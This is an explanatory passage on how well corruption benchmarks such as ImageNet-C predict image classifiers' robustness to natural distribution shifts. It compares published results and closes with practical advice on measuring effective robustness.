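Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in the same year. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on this set from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs from the same categories barely changed, going from 7.9% to 8.0%, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. The same methods also helped on photographs with real blur.

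The methods helped little with other natural shifts. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shop fronts had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on French ones. With each of four augmentations, its error on the French pictures was between 55.4% and 59.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested clothing pictures with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. AugMix raised the score on these by 2.2 points and on ordinary clothing pictures by 2.8, so it didn't narrow the gap.

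DeepAugment and AugMix change texture and fine detail. In these results, they helped when the natural shift also changed these, but not when it mainly changed other features, as between French and Mexican pharmacies.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

A better choice of corruptions might predict performance under natural shifts more accurately. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlapping scores. Five groups roughly match spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, while the sixth is mixed. They then drew thousands of random benchmarks from the groups and checked how well each predicted how much accuracy 21 networks lost on five natural test sets.

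| Corruptions in the benchmark | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|
| 6, from two groups | 0.67 |
| 6, from three groups | 0.69 |
| 6, one from each group | 0.72 |
| 12, two from each group | 0.74 |
| 18, three from each group | 0.75 |

Among sets of six corruptions, those drawn from more groups gave better predictions. Drawing unequal numbers from each group made the predictions worse. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (a related test of how often small alterations to an image change the predicted label) averaged 0.70 and 0.65. Both did better than the new benchmarks on ImageNetV2, but Laugros and colleagues couldn't explain why.

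The differences between benchmarks are modest for a sample of 21 networks. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Testing every benchmark on the same networks removes some of this uncertainty, but the exact ranking of benchmarks could still change with other networks.

### Different pictures and different measures

Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree mainly because they tested different pictures. They agree on ImageNet-R, where Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, about the same as the 10.7-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues had found. They disagree about whether such a case is typical. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over only to real pictures that look similar to the corruptions, which fits both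 sets of results, although they didn't test this on natural shifts.

Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2, while Laugros and colleagues found one above 0.85. The difference comes largely from how they measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which doesn't remove the influence of clean accuracy. Suppose three ordinary networks have clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. They lose 14, 12 and 10 points on new photographs, and 40, 35 and 30 points under corruptions. The two losses correlate perfectly, but none of the networks has effective robustness, because their accuracies on the new photographs fall on a straight line when plotted against clean accuracy.

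Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the networks had comparable clean accuracies, as their measure requires. But the networks range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, and even a smaller ResNeXt-101 had a clean error nine percentage points lower than ResNet-18's in the 2019 tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich. Recalculating the correlations using effective robustness would show how much of the predictive power remains.

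The plain drop is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how much accuracy a finished network will lose, while effective robustness is better for judging whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy.

### Networks trained on web pictures

For large pretrained networks, it is hard to tell which shifts are new. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet-R consists of drawings and other renditions, which are common on Instagram, so the network had probably been trained on similar pictures. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, whose collectors had excluded renditions, lowered the error by only about one percentage point.

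Li and colleagues make the same argument about corruptions in their 2025 paper on LAION-C. They compared each benchmark with the LAION web collection using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in a network's features. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C's artificial distortions. The 58 networks they tested scored similarly on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but very differently on LAION-C.

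Robustness was uneven in one of these networks, a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images. It was 99.8% accurate on clean images in the 16 categories, 88.2% when brightness was altered in a checkerboard pattern, and 24.6% when small image patches were stuck over the object. Fine-tuning on the six distortions raised the last two scores to 97.8% and 67.4%, so lost information alone doesn't explain the low scores before fine-tuning.

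This is strong evidence that robustness to familiar corruptions doesn't guarantee robustness to unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence that exposure to blurred and noisy web pictures caused the high ImageNet-C scores, because the networks also differ in size and design. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without such pictures.

More realistic distortions can expose similar gaps. In 2026 tests by Saxena and colleagues, the Qwen models performed well under strong JPEG compression but badly under elastic transformation.

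Across the nine large networks in the 2025 DINOv3 comparison, robustness to corruptions and accuracy on the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2 have a correlation of about 0.8 after controlling for clean accuracy. When a straight line is fitted to the networks' clean and ImageNetV2 accuracies, DINOv3, the most robust to corruptions, is 0.8 points above the line, and EVA-CLIP, the second least robust, is 0.6 points below it. The correlation is much higher than the 0.24 of 2020, but it is based on nine networks and on differences of less than a point, and each ImageNetV2 accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

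### What a tester can infer from a corruption score

A good score on noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG is a reasonable sign that a network will cope with other faults that damage texture, such as a slightly different blur. The inference is safer if the robustness comes from varied training rather than training on one kind of noise. If the developer used augmentation, a run on ImageNet-C-bar takes little extra effort and can reveal a method that works only on the standard test. The tester should check the result for each corruption, because strong results on one or two of the ten can raise the average even if the others are weak.

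A corruption score is a poor guide to how well a classifier handles unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects, or shops and products from another country. Testing for these requires labelled pictures from the place where the system will work. Geometric distortion and dirt that covers part of the lens also need their own tests, even though they are camera faults.

Plain accuracy on those pictures is the right measure for choosing between finished networks. Effective robustness helps determine whether a training method is responsible for the result. To calculate it, the tester runs a dozen or more ordinary networks on the same pictures and fits the line. This requires a fairly large number of pictures. With 1,000, the 3 points in the earlier example would be barely distinguishable from chance, even ignoring any error in the line.
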